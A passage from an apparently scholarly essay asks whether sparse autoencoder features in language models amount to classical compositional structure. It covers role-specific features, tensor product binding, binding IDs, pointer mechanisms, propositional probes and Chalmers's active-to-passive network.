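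They could also edit one role at a time by subtracting the feature for the old name and adding the feature for the new one. More than 80 per cent of the time, the model's next word was the same as when the activations were fully substituted. This is weak evidence for the subject name, because the unedited model often agreed nearly as well. For the indirect object, it shows that the model responds to a feature specific to both a name and a role.

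SAEs trained without labels recovered only part of this dictionary. In one attention head that uses both names, they reliably found features for individual names as indirect object but few for names as subject. The subject features are slightly smaller, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank the indirect-object features, the SAEs found more subject features. A dictionary can therefore lack a feature for Mary as subject even though the model represents and uses that information.

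Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a small SAE on the same task, with 16 names. Every name had a feature with an average activation of 30 to 52 when the name was the indirect object and no more than 7 when it was the subject. Munigety recorded these activations at the last word of the prompt, where the model is about to produce the indirect object. The pattern is therefore what we would expect from a role-specific feature, but also from a feature that means "the next word is Mary" and doesn't represent grammatical role.

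These features track the role reliably, but much of the model's answer depends on something else. Removing one feature lowered the model's preference for the right name by about 0.7 from a typical value of 3.7, measured as a difference in logits (the scores from which the model computes its next-word probabilities). The model still answered 98 per cent of prompts correctly with the fifteen most selective features removed at once. When Munigety reworded the prompts ("it was John who handed a book to"), the features kept firing, but removing one had less than half its earlier effect.

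### How many features it would take

The most common objection to role-specific features is that there would have to be too many. In a simple clause, the number is the sum over all roles of the words that can fill each one. With 80 nouns in two roles and 16 verbs in one, that is

$$80 \times 2 + 16 = 176$$

A vocabulary of 50,000 words in 20 roles would need up to 50,000 × 20 = 1,000,000 role-specific features. Existing dictionaries reach that size, although Zhang and McCoy call the number of word-and-slot concepts for natural language "hopelessly large". *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a typical SAE has hundreds of thousands to millions of features, and the smallest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained has about a million.

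A million role-specific features would fill that dictionary and leave almost no room for bridges, legal terms or faulty code. They would also be hard to learn, because most combinations of a word and a role are rare. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary must be to contain a feature for it. An SAE would probably learn a feature for "cats" as a subject long before it learned one for "treasurers" as an indirect object, yet the model may handle both.

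Munigety observed something like this with eight names that were not in the SAE's training data. GPT-2 completed every prompt correctly, but the SAE had no separate feature for each name. One feature fired most strongly for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, another for Lucy and Emma, and a third for Peter and Paul. This SAE had only 1,024 features and was trained on 2,000 prompts, so a larger one might have separated the names better. The result still illustrates that a model can put a word in a role even when the dictionary has no separate feature for that word.

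### Two clauses, one active set

Even with a complete dictionary of word-role features, the set of active features doesn't determine which subject goes with which verb and object. Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate this problem with the question of who loves Mary and who hates Sally. Similarly, "cats chase dogs and birds eat worms" has the same active set as "birds chase dogs and cats eat worms", "cats chase worms and birds eat dogs" and "birds chase worms and cats eat dogs". For n clauses that share no words, there are n! ways to match subjects to verbs and n! ways to match objects to verbs, so (n!)² sentences share one active set, or 36 sentences for three clauses.

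Fodor and Pylyshyn also worked out the consequences of trying to repair the scheme with more specific features, such as being the agent who loves Mary. The table shows that repair and two others applied to the vocabulary of 80 nouns and 16 verbs.

| Type of feature | Number needed | What remains unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| cats-as-subject | 176 | which subject and object go with which verb |
| cats-as-subject-of-chase | 2,560 | "cats chase dogs and birds chase worms" against "cats chase worms and birds chase dogs" |
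| cats-as-subject-of-chasing-dogs | 102,400 | "cats chase dogs because birds eat worms" against "birds eat worms because cats chase dogs" |
| cats-as-subject-of-clause-1 | 352 for two clauses | any sentence with a third clause |

The third row is Fodor and Pylyshyn's repair. Each feature specifies a whole simple sentence, so the repair needs as many features as there are simple sentences. With 20,000 nouns and 5,000 verbs, that is two trillion features. Even the second row would need 200 million, while Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary has 34 million. To show how fast the number of sentences grows with length, Fodor and Pylyshyn cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. They also point out that their repair fails for "because", as the table shows, and presume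 that nobody would want another set of primitive features to deal with it.

Numbering the clauses, as in the last row, is a much less demanding repair, which they did not consider. It resolves all the two-clause examples in the table, including those with "because". But each additional clause needs a new copy of the whole vocabulary, and each level of nesting adds still more roles. The copies are also unrelated, so "cats chase dogs and birds eat worms" and "birds eat worms and cats chase dogs" would have no features in common apart from "and", even though they describe the same events.

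A transformer may also avoid the problem by using its separate vector for each token. The features active at "dogs" could describe the first clause and those active at "worms" the second, so each set would only have to supply the structure within its own clause. The two-clause problem remains for any vector that has to represent the whole sentence, such as the one at the full stop.

### Whether cats-as-subject contains cats

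A dictionary with all the features a simple sentence needs may still lack constituents in the classical sense, because "cats" may be part of only the feature's label, as "A" was for the node labelled "A&B". Fodor and Pylyshyn make this objection to role-specific features. They write that the only relation between the features "Mary-object" and "Mary-subject" is orthographic, meaning that their labels share some letters.

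If cats-as-subject and cats-as-object are unrelated atoms, a model has to learn separately that each goes with having whiskers. A model trained on enough text might well learn both associations, but its representations would not explain systematicity.

The directions might contain the missing connection. In Wattenberg and Viégas's model, the same matrix A turns every concept vector into its echo, so the two cat features are related in the same way as the two dog features. Comparing the two cat directions would not reveal this, since they are nearly perpendicular, just as cat-as-subject and dog-as-object are. One has to find a single matrix that works for many words, including words that were not used to fit it. The extra words are needed because some matrix will always fit the original pairs if the first vectors in the pairs are linearly independent (none of them is a weighted sum of the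 others). Wattenberg and Viégas note that knowing such matrices would help to organise a catalogue of features, but an SAE does not output them.

Zhang and McCoy's formula connects the features more explicitly by producing the 154 noun features from 77 word vectors and two role vectors. The vector for "actor" therefore helps determine both actor-as-subject and actor-as-object. They conclude that a dictionary of features can have further internal structure. If a model builds its states this way, "actor" is a better candidate for a constituent than either of the role-specific features that a dictionary would list.

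Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated this view. They allowed that giving features a combinatorial syntax of their own would avoid the explosion of primitive features, but thought this would "give up the game", because the relations among a feature's parts would then be the classical relations among the parts of a sentence. Atomic role-specific features can distinguish simple sentences, but they share no parts and so leave systematicity unexplained. Features built from a word and a role do share parts, but then the syntax is in how the model builds their directions, which a list of active features does not show.

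## The view that binding supplies the syntax

Perhaps a dictionary of sparse features supplies at most the vocabulary, and the syntax comes from a separate mechanism that binds fillers to roles, or items to one another. Wattenberg and Viégas take roughly this position when they argue that the success of feature-finding methods is incomplete without an account of how networks relate features. A model could do the binding inside a single vector or between the vectors at different token positions, and an SAE would miss different things in each case.

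### Binding inside one vector

The best-known proposal for binding inside a vector is the tensor product representation (TPR), which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published in 1990. A TPR treats a structure as a collection of fillers, each paired with a role. Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. To bind them, one multiplies each entry of the filler by each entry of the role, which gives a matrix written f ⊗ r. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of these matrices:

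$$M = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Vectors with two entries are enough to see how this works. Let cats be (2, 1), chase (1, 1) and dogs (0, 3). They add up to (3, 5) in any order. Now let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (1, 1), and leave the verb aside for a moment. With cats as subject and dogs as object, the TPR is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\3&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\4&3\end{pmatrix}$$

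With dogs as subject and cats as object, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first columns are the same because both role vectors begin with 1, which makes that column the sum of the two noun vectors. The second column contains only the object, because the second entry of the subject's role vector is 0.

Unbinding recovers a filler from the whole. One multiplies the matrix by a vector u, which gives

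$$Mu = \sum_i f_i\,(r_i \cdot u)$$

If u has an inner product of 1 with the subject role and 0 with every other role, multiplying the matrix by u leaves only the subject. Here u is (1, −1), so unbinding the subject means subtracting the second column from the first. This gives (2, 4) − (0, 3) = (2, 1), which is cats, for the first matrix, and (2, 4) − (2, 1) = (0, 3), which is dogs, for the second. The vector (0, 1) recovers the object in the same way.

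The same (1, −1) works for any subject, including a word that has never been a subject before, whereas a dictionary of atomic role-specific features needs a new feature for each new subject. However, although cats is the subject in the first matrix, its vector is neither a row nor a column of that matrix. A TPR therefore meets the classical standard more easily on Aydede's lenient reading, which requires only that operations can access the parts, than on the reading that requires the parts to be explicitly present.

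Exact unbinding has a condition: the role vectors must be linearly independent. Adding the verb breaks the condition in this example, because there is no room for a third independent vector in two dimensions. Suppose the verb role is (0, 1), which equals the object role minus the subject role. The matrices for the full sentences are then

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\4&4\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\4&2\end{pmatrix}$$

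They still differ, but unbinding the subject of "cats chase dogs" now gives (1, 0), which is cats minus chase. No other u would do better, because (1, −1) is the only vector that picks out the subject and cancels the object. Role vectors with three entries solve the problem. If the subject and object roles each get a zero at the end and the verb role is (0, 0, 1), unbinding recovers all three words exactly. McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can be very accurate in practice even when the roles are not independent.

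A TPR also takes up a lot of space. If fillers and roles each had 5,120 entries, the length of the activation vectors in one mid-sized language model, the matrix would have about 26 million. Wattenberg and Viégas call the basic construction a cheat for this reason, and much of the later literature looks for ways to compress it. A model could also use small fillers and roles. Fillers with 200 entries and roles with 20 would give a matrix of 4,000 numbers, which fits. McCoy and colleagues allow for any such arrangement by adding a linear transformation W and an offset b that turn the matrix into a vector of the right length:

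$$h = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

They report that vectors of this form closely approximate the states of several language models.

### What a dictionary makes of a product

The subject role in a TPR occupies a subspace rather than a single direction. Cats-as-subject and dogs-as-subject point in different directions, and the possible subjects together span as many dimensions as the filler vectors do. An SAE describes a state with single directions, so it could have a feature for each subject, or perhaps one for something all subjects share, but it cannot represent the role itself. It also has nothing that corresponds to unbinding, which is an operation for reading the vector rather than a component of it.

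Wattenberg and Viégas work out what happens when a model multiplies two vectors that each contain several concepts. Let x and y be sparse sums of the same m concept vectors, with coefficients aᵢ and bⱼ, and let π be a linear map that compresses the product to the size of an ordinary activation vector. Then

$$\pi(x y^{\mathsf T}) = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, \pi(v_i v_j^{\mathsf T})$$

Product binding gives every pair of concepts its own direction, so m concepts can produce up to m² features. With 10,000 concepts, that is up to 100 million features, about three times as many as in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Additive binding with a matrix produces only twice as many features as concepts.

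Most of these features would also be too rare to learn. If two concepts each occur independently in one vector in a thousand, the pair occurs in one vector in a million. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that there may be enough data to find "inspiring" and "architecture" but not "inspiring architecture". They call features that are out of reach for this reason "dark matter". An SAE could therefore fail on this kind of binding in two ways, by learning a separate feature for each common combination and by missing the rare ones.

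They see something similar in a dictionary that Bricken and colleagues published in 2023. It has no general feature for English prepositions, but it has one for prepositions in scientific and statistical text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. This is weak evidence of multiplication inside the model, since SAE training itself favours a single feature for things that often occur together. But if such features really are products, it might be possible to factor them into the concepts behind them. Zhang and McCoy's formula already does this for one sentence template, where the researchers knew the words and roles in advance.

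### One active set for each token

The arguments about a single vector matter less if a transformer never has to fit a whole sentence into one vector. An SAE applied at every token of "cats chase dogs" gives three sets of active features in order, {cats}, {chase} and {dogs}. The reversed sentence gives {dogs}, {chase} and {cats}. "Cats chase cats" has a cats feature at two positions, so the repetition is visible. On this view, the model's state is an array of sets indexed by token position, and the index contains information that no single set does.

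Syntax also requires grammatical relations between the tokens in an array. In "dogs are chased by cats", the cats do the chasing even though "dogs" comes first, so something has to connect the tokens in the right way. In a transformer, attention does this. Each position computes a query, and each earlier position has a key and a value. The position then copies in the values whose keys best match its query. A relation between two words could thus exist as a potential match between their vectors, without being a feature of either.

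Some models seem to leave information spread across the vectors at different tokens. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studies texts that describe the contents of several boxes and then change those contents. It reports that classifiers could not consistently read the contents of all the boxes from Llama-3.1-70B's vector at the final token. To answer a question about one box, such a model would have to fetch the contents from earlier tokens.

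### Binding IDs

In an influential experiment, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied how a language model selects which information to retrieve. For *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, they gave models prompts that placed two people in different capitals, for example Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city one of them lived in. The model can't have learned the answer in training, because the pairing of people and countries is new in each prompt.

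Their hypothesis is that the model attaches a label, called a binding ID, to each member of a pair. Alice and France get one label, and Bob and Thailand get another. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's label. More precisely, the activation for a person e in pair k is a content vector plus an ID vector, and so is the activation for a country a:

$$Z_{\text{person}} = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{\text{country}} = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

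If this is right, changing the content should leave the label intact. Feng and Steinhardt ran LLaMA-30b on two prompts and replaced the activation for the first country in one with the activation for the first country in the other. The model then paired Alice with the new country, and its answers about Bob stayed the same. The hypothesis also predicts that an activation's position should hardly matter. LLaMA adds position information again at each layer, so Feng and Steinhardt could change an activation's apparent position in the text. Reversing the apparent order of the two people, or of the two countries, had little effect on the pairing, apart from a general bias towards countries that appeared later.

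They then edited the labels directly. Averaging the difference between second-pair and first-pair activations over 500 samples should cancel out the content and leave only the difference between the labels. Adding this difference to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's should swap the countries' labels. The table shows how often the model's answers matched the original text, after correcting for its general preference for some answers.

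| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's labels | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same size | 97–98% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most informative because the second edit repaired the effect of the first, as one would expect if the model only checks whether two labels match. If the edits had just damaged the activations, making both should have been worse than making one.

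The labels also transfer between tasks. With three pairs in the prompt, guessing would be right a third of the time. Labels estimated from other prompts of the same kind gave 88 per cent accuracy, labels from prompts about people and fruit gave 80 per cent, and labels from prompts about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent. Labels from sentences of the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" gave 87 per cent. Since those sentences contain both pairs, the labels can't just mark which words share a sentence.

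Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in all sufficiently large models of the LLaMA and Pythia families, but not for every task. In one multiple-choice task, the letter for a negative film review was either "A" or "C", and Tulu-13b's activations at the end of the word "Negative" contained the letter itself. Copying these activations from a prompt with the other lettering changed almost all the answers, although the tokens at those positions were the same in both prompts. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. An SAE would have a better chance of finding direct binding, because the letter has a meaning of its own.

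### Why a label may have no feature

A binding ID, by contrast, has no meaning outside the text in which it occurs. The same label can connect Alice with France in one prompt and red with square in another, so the texts in which a label is active have no topic or word in common.

There may not even be a fixed set of labels. Feng and Steinhardt found that weighted sums of known labels also worked as labels, as long as the two labels in use were far enough apart. When they were close together, the model did no better than chance. From this, Wattenberg and Viégas conclude that a model could use effectively random labels in each text. Dictionary learning depends on directions that recur across many activation vectors, so it might not pick up any useful signal from such labels.

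The labels look less arbitrary since Qin Dai, Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui found in 2024 that they follow the order in which a text introduces its entities. According to the summary in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a few dimensions of the entity's activation encode this order, and moving the activation along them changes which attribute the model assigns to the entity. An SAE could plausibly have features for "first item" and "second item". The active sets for the capitals prompt would then include {Alice, first}, {France, first}, {Bob, second} and {Thailand, second}, and a reader could tell from them which person lives in which country.

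But this works only if the four sets stay separate. Their union is {Alice, Bob, France, Thailand, first, second}, which fits either pairing, just as the set {red, blue, square, circle} fits two different pictures. Even if the dictionary contains every feature needed to express the pairing, one can recover it only by comparing the sets at different tokens, not from a list of the most active features in the passage.

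### Order, names and pointers

A shared ID is one of several ways to connect two items. A programmer might instead use a pointer, which is a reference to the place where something is stored. Wattenberg and Viégas sketch how a transformer could do the same. Let tᵢ be the vector for one token, pⱼ the code for the position of another, and Aᵣ a matrix for a particular relation. The first token can then refer to the second by means of

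$$t_i + A_r p_j$$

A pointer, unlike a shared label, has a direction, since only one of the two tokens refers to the other. Wattenberg and Viégas think that a circuit Nikhil Prakash and colleagues discovered in 2024 works roughly like this, because it includes attention heads that move and read information about position. In 2025, Prakash and colleagues described a related pattern, the lookback, in which attention matches a pointer at a later token with an address at an earlier one and retrieves the information stored there.

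Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested what the reference consists of. In one of their examples, the model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and has to say what Tim loves. The second prompt reads "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea" and asks about Ann. The researchers copied the vector at the last token from the second prompt to the first, just before the model would retrieve an answer. They could then identify the kind of reference from the word the model produced:

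- "Jam" means that the copied vector referred to the second clause by its place in the list. This is the positional mechanism, which earlier work took to be the main one.
- "Ale" means that it referred to Ann by name, so the model looked for whatever Ann loves in the first prompt. This is the lexical mechanism.
- "Pie" means that it contained a pointer to pie itself, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the reflexive mechanism.

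All three mechanisms played a part in each of nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of twenty clauses, the positional mechanism worked well for the first and last clauses but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from clauses close to the right one. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were much more exact. For one of the models, Gemma-2-2b, a formula that combined all three predicted the distribution of answers with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. The positional mechanism alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than assuming that every clause was equally likely.

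A pointer to "pie" is easy to confuse with the answer "pie", so Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the experiment with an answer, "cod", that did not occur in the first prompt. Copying the vector at the same layer no longer produced that answer, because the pointer had nothing to refer to. Copying it one layer later did make the model output "cod", because by then the vector contained the word itself.

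The reflexive mechanism is useful because attention can't reach later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" can't include information about "tea", which comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to start from "tea" and follow a reference back to "Tim".

These results are compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that location hardly matters. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "position" to mean a clause's number in the list, which the model can store in the activation itself, so it would remain there when someone changed the activation's apparent location. Their results do show that binding in these models is less uniform than a single system of labels. It also differs from a pointer in a computer program, because the reference can shift to neighbouring clauses. But Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed people's trouble with deeply nested sentences on limited memory, and one could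 explain confusions in a list of twenty clauses the same way.

### Reading out propositions

Chalmers suggested adding probes that detect which concepts belong together. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a system of this kind for Tulu-2-13b. Each input text describes two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. Four probes detect names, countries, occupations and foods at each token. The system then pairs each attribute with the name whose binding vector is most similar to its own. If the vector for "nurse" is most similar to the one for "Greg", the system outputs WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

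To measure this similarity, Feng and colleagues had to find where the model stores its binding information. They took a text with two pairs and moved both labels to the midpoint between them, so that the model could match people to countries only at chance. Then they looked for small changes to a person's and a country's activations that together restored the correct answers. Changes in 50 of the 5,120 dimensions were enough. Swapping two people's activations in only those dimensions swapped their attributes. This also worked with a third person, although the researchers had found the dimensions using only texts with two people.

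Feng and colleagues set up the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and their Spanish translations. They scored the probes by the overlap between the extracted and true propositions, which is the number in both sets divided by the number in either. The probes scored 90 per cent on the stories and 78 per cent in Spanish, while asking the model directly gave 98 and 78 per cent. When the researchers replaced the fifty dimensions with fifty random ones, the probes' scores fell to about 30 per cent, so most of their success depends on the binding information. Telling the model to "Always answer the opposite" reduced the score for direct questions to about 50 per cent but hardly affected the probes.

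This is the clearest example so far of vocabulary and grammar being separate. The four probes supply the vocabulary, as a dictionary's features would, and a separate comparison between tokens assembles the propositions. An SAE could replace the probes but would not help with the comparison.

The grammar is very small, though. The system treats a country as where someone lives and an occupation as what someone does. It doesn't extract these relations from the model, so it couldn't distinguish living in Italy from having been born there. The similarity measure is also symmetric, so it could show that Greg and Laura belong together in "Greg loves Laura" but not who loves whom. With three people, the measure did not clearly separate the second from the third. Feng and colleagues leave the binding of fillers to roles for later work.

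*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) extends the account of binding to relations. Its texts give several facts about each person, for example that Jose was born in Austin and now lives in Berlin. A label for Jose alone would connect him with both cities without showing which one he was born in and which one he lives in. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the activation for each city encodes two numbers, which give the person's and the relation's places in the order the text introduces them. Plotted along the two most informative directions, the activations form a grid. If Jose is the second person introduced and current residence is the second relation, Berlin would be in the cell for the second person and the second relation.

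To test whether the models use the grid, Dai and colleagues asked them analogy questions, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where Perm is the city where Sean lives. Shifting the activation for the example city by one relation lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the answer for the next relation. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions made the models much less accurate, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

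A pair of numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, is much closer to a role than a single shared label is. But the second number stands for "the second relation in this text", not for the relation of living somewhere. To turn the cell into a proposition, we would have to learn from elsewhere in the model which relation came second.

### Two bindings at one token

All these mechanisms work most easily when each token belongs to one fact. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, tested whether one token can represent two entities. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of a series of characters and trained classifiers to identify their traits from the model's activations. When Alice came just before Bob, the classifiers could identify both characters' traits at the tokens for Bob. The directions for the two were nearly unrelated. The vector therefore has something like two roles,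 current entity and prior entity, with a trait in each.

Under a simple TPR, we would expect traits with similar directions in one role to have similar directions in the other. The correlation was only 0.34, and Bogdan and Lindsey conclude that one role's set of directions is not just a rotation of the other's. A linear map that stretches some directions more than others could also change these similarities, so the result doesn't rule out systematic binding. But it makes it less likely that the model uses one vector for "tall" and only rotates it for the second role.

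The model also makes only limited use of the prior-entity information. It uses this information to determine who came after Alice and whether neighbouring characters have opposite traits, but it retrieves the tall character's name from the tokens that describe that character. When Bogdan and Lindsey edited the information about Alice at Bob's tokens, her name became no more or less likely as an answer. So a classifier could recover a binding from a vector that the model did not use to retrieve it.

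This seems to be a handicap when a sentence forces two bindings onto one word. People easily understand "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", but "food" has to go with both Alice's preparing and Bob's consuming. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance when asked what Bob prepares, and several much larger models also often made mistakes. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food"), so they could handle the words and the question. The newest models in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, usually got the original version right too. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that these two may have developed a better way of binding, but could not examine their internals. For the older models, the results support the idea that most of the syntax is in the array and that a single vector can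 handle little of it.

### Links or constituents

It remains unclear whether shared IDs give a model constituent structure or only links between items. Some evidence supports constituent structure. Swapping IDs swaps the answers, so having the same ID is a physical relation that helps cause the model's behaviour, as Fodor and Pylyshyn required. The parts are also reusable, since the researchers could replace France with another country without changing the rest of the pair. By contrast, a node labelled "Alice lives in Paris" would have no part to replace.

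But sharing a label is symmetric and transitive, so if A shares a label with B, and B shares it with C, then A shares it with C. This is a problem for "Alice loves Bob and Bob loves Carol". Suppose that words belonging to the same fact share a label, and that both mentions of Bob do too, since Feng and colleagues found that expressions for the same person have the same binding vector. Then Alice, Bob and Carol all share one label, and nothing distinguishes the sentence from "Carol loves Bob and Bob loves Alice".

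A model could avoid this with more than one kind of label. In Feng and Steinhardt's equations, an ID has one vector for the person and another for the country, which might be enough to mark the two sides of an asymmetric relation. Their prompts don't test this, because a person never changes places with a country. The grid that Dai and colleagues found goes further, since Bob could be an entity in one fact and an attribute in another. Each such addition makes the labels more like roles and binding IDs more like a TPR.

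A classical expression can also be part of a larger one. "Alice lives in Paris" can follow "Bill thinks that" or "it is false that". Two words with the same ID don't by themselves provide anything that could stand for the complete fact. Pointers are more promising, because a pointer can lead to a record that contains further pointers, which is how computers routinely build nested lists. A transformer may have suitable records. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, earlier studies found that the last item in a clause collects information about the others, so a pointer to that token would point to something complex. In their own experiments, though, the model only had to retrieve a single word from a clause and never had to use the clause as part of a larger one.

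*One mechanism for many mental spaces* proposes an additional index for the situation in which an attribute holds, such as what somebody believes. With this index, a model could store both that Bill believes the cup is blue and that it is actually green. Representing what Ann thinks Bill believes would require either more than one such index per attribute or an index for Bill's beliefs that could itself carry an index for Ann's.

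## The view that the classical standard is too strict

The tensor product for "cats chase dogs" is a matrix from which we can recover the vector for "cats", although that vector is neither a row nor a column of the matrix. A strict classicist concludes that "cats" is not a constituent. We could instead conclude that the standard is too strict, and that a representation can be compositional without containing its parts if we can reliably build it from them and recover them from it.

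### Composition without containment

This view rests on a distinction between concatenative and functional compositionality, which the philosopher Tim van Gelder set out in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989) and developed in a longer article in 1990. Every compositional scheme has primitive items, expressions, and rules that determine which items are constituents of which expressions. These rules don't specify the physical form of an expression. In a concatenative scheme, each expression literally contains its constituents, as the printed formula "(P&Q)" contains a printed "P". A functionally compositional scheme requires only general and reliable processes for producing an expression from its constituents and for recovering those constituents from the expression.

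Van Gelder's example is a notation that replaces the formulas of logic with numbers. Suppose "not" has the number 3 and P has the number 5. The number for "not P" uses them as powers of the first two primes:

$$2^3 \times 3^5 = 8 \times 243 = 1944$$

Factorising 1944 into 2³ × 3⁵ recovers the 3, the 5 and their order, since the reverse order would produce 2⁵ × 3³ = 864. But the printed numeral "1944" contains neither a 3 nor a 5. The notation can express everything that ordinary logical notation can, although its expressions don't contain their constituents.

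Van Gelder placed several connectionist models in the same category, including Smolensky's tensor products. He wrote that "representations of structure need not be structured representations". He admitted that connectionists had scarcely begun to build processes that respond to such hidden structure. He thought the best argument for the classical approach might be that nobody would manage to build them for the full range of human thought.

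### From active to passive without unpacking

A year later, Chalmers's *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (1990) described a network that carried out one such process. It turned active sentences like "John loves Michael" into passive ones like "Michael is loved by John". Five names for each of the two noun positions and five verbs gave 125 sentences of each kind.

Chalmers first trained a recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM), a type of network designed by Jordan Pollack, to compress the sentences. The network has 39 input units, 13 hidden units and 39 output units. The input is divided into three slots of 13 units, and each word has its own pattern over 13 units. The network learns to reproduce its input from the activations of the hidden layer, so those 13 activations become a code for all three items. Since this code is the same size as a word's pattern, it can fill a slot in another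 round of compression. An active sentence takes one round. A passive sentence takes three. Two rounds encode "is loved" and "by John", each with a blank in the third slot, and the last combines the results with "Michael".

A second network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, learned to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for the matching passive one. Chalmers trained it on 75 of the 125 pairs and tested it on the other 50, using the RAAM to decode its outputs. All 50 were correct, and so were all 50 in the reverse direction.

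The second network had never encountered those pairs, so it can't have been looking up the answers. It also worked directly on the compressed codes. This matters because, as Chalmers (1993) explains in *Connectionism and compositionality*, a network that had to extract the words before rearranging them would essentially be running a classical program on unusual hardware.

The tensor product example shows how a process can rearrange a sentence without first extracting its words. One fixed matrix swaps the subject and the object:

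$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\4&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix has cats as subject and dogs as object, and the result has them reversed. The second column of the result is the vector for cats, because with these role vectors that column always contains the object. But the process doesn't have to extract the two nouns before swapping them, and the same matrix swaps any other pair.

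Chalmers's test was easier than the perfect score suggests. The RAAM had trained on all 250 sentences, so only the second network had to deal with anything new. Its 75 training pairs would also have included each name about 15 times as subject and 15 times as object. The result therefore concerns new combinations of familiar words in familiar positions. It also doesn't rule out that the second network's hidden units separated out the names. Chalmers acknowledged that people don't need to hear more than half of all possible sentences before they can form the passive. He wanted to show that such a network could exist, not to model how people learn.

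### Whether an absent part can cause anything

Chalmers presented the experiment as a counterexample to Fodor and McLaughlin's 1990 reply to Smolensky. On the classical account, a system infers A from A&B because A&B contains an A that can affect what the system does. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that the constituents of a tensor product are not present when the whole is, and so cannot cause anything. According to Aydede, they seem willing to grant that tensor products have constituents in an extended sense, but accuse Smolensky of confusing having a structure with representing one.

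Van Gelder draws the same distinction in his slogan, so the two sides largely agree about what these representations are like. They disagree about whether a process can respond to structure that a representation encodes but does not have. Aydede finds that the classical side offers little argument beyond asking how else it could work. He treats the matter as empirical and judges it "not proven".

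Smolensky replied by separating two levels of explanation. At the lower level, activation passes along connections, and each step depends on individual units and weights. Constituents are not separate items at this level, and Smolensky accepted that they have no causal role of the classical kind. At the higher level, we still need constituents to explain which outputs the network produces and why it treats one subject like another. In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Guarini draws on this reply to argue that connectionists can explain systematicity without implementing a classical architecture. Guarini concedes that the explanation has to mention constituents, but denies that the mechanism has to operate on them one by one.

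Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that, even if hidden structure could have effects, Smolensky had not shown why minds have to be systematic. Perhaps he could wire a network so that it can represent aRb whenever it can represent bRa, but he could just as well wire one so that it can represent the last of the Mohicans whenever it can represent aRb. Chalmers answered that badly wired networks are irrelevant, since a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. He accepted that connectionists still had to explain how development reliably produces the right wiring. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) mentions Robert Hadley's reply that one can also program a classical architecture to be unsystematic.

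Lormand doubts that hidden structure would be useful in reasoning. He imagines tiny clerks in the head who write sentences on blackboards and save space by storing each one as an abbreviation. To draw a conclusion, they have to write the sentence out in full again, so they still depend on a language with parts. If they instead learned direct links between abbreviations, they would need a separate link for every case, and what they learned about coffee in a cup would not help them with tea in a bag.

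Chalmers's network is a small counterexample. It went directly from one code to another, and after 75 examples it could handle 50 more. A process can generalise over a RAAM's codes because sentences with similar grammar tend to get similar codes, whereas the clerks' abbreviations can be arbitrary. One transformation and five names are too few to show how far this would extend. If it did extend to most of thought, Aydede would count it as a win for classicism, because the network would meet the two conditions of 1988.

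### What makes a sparse feature present

Sparse features seem much closer to ordinary constituents than Chalmers's RAAM codes were. In a RAAM, the pattern for "John" varies with the word's position in the sentence. An active sparse feature adds the same direction to the reconstruction wherever it occurs, and a researcher can measure its strength or subtract it.

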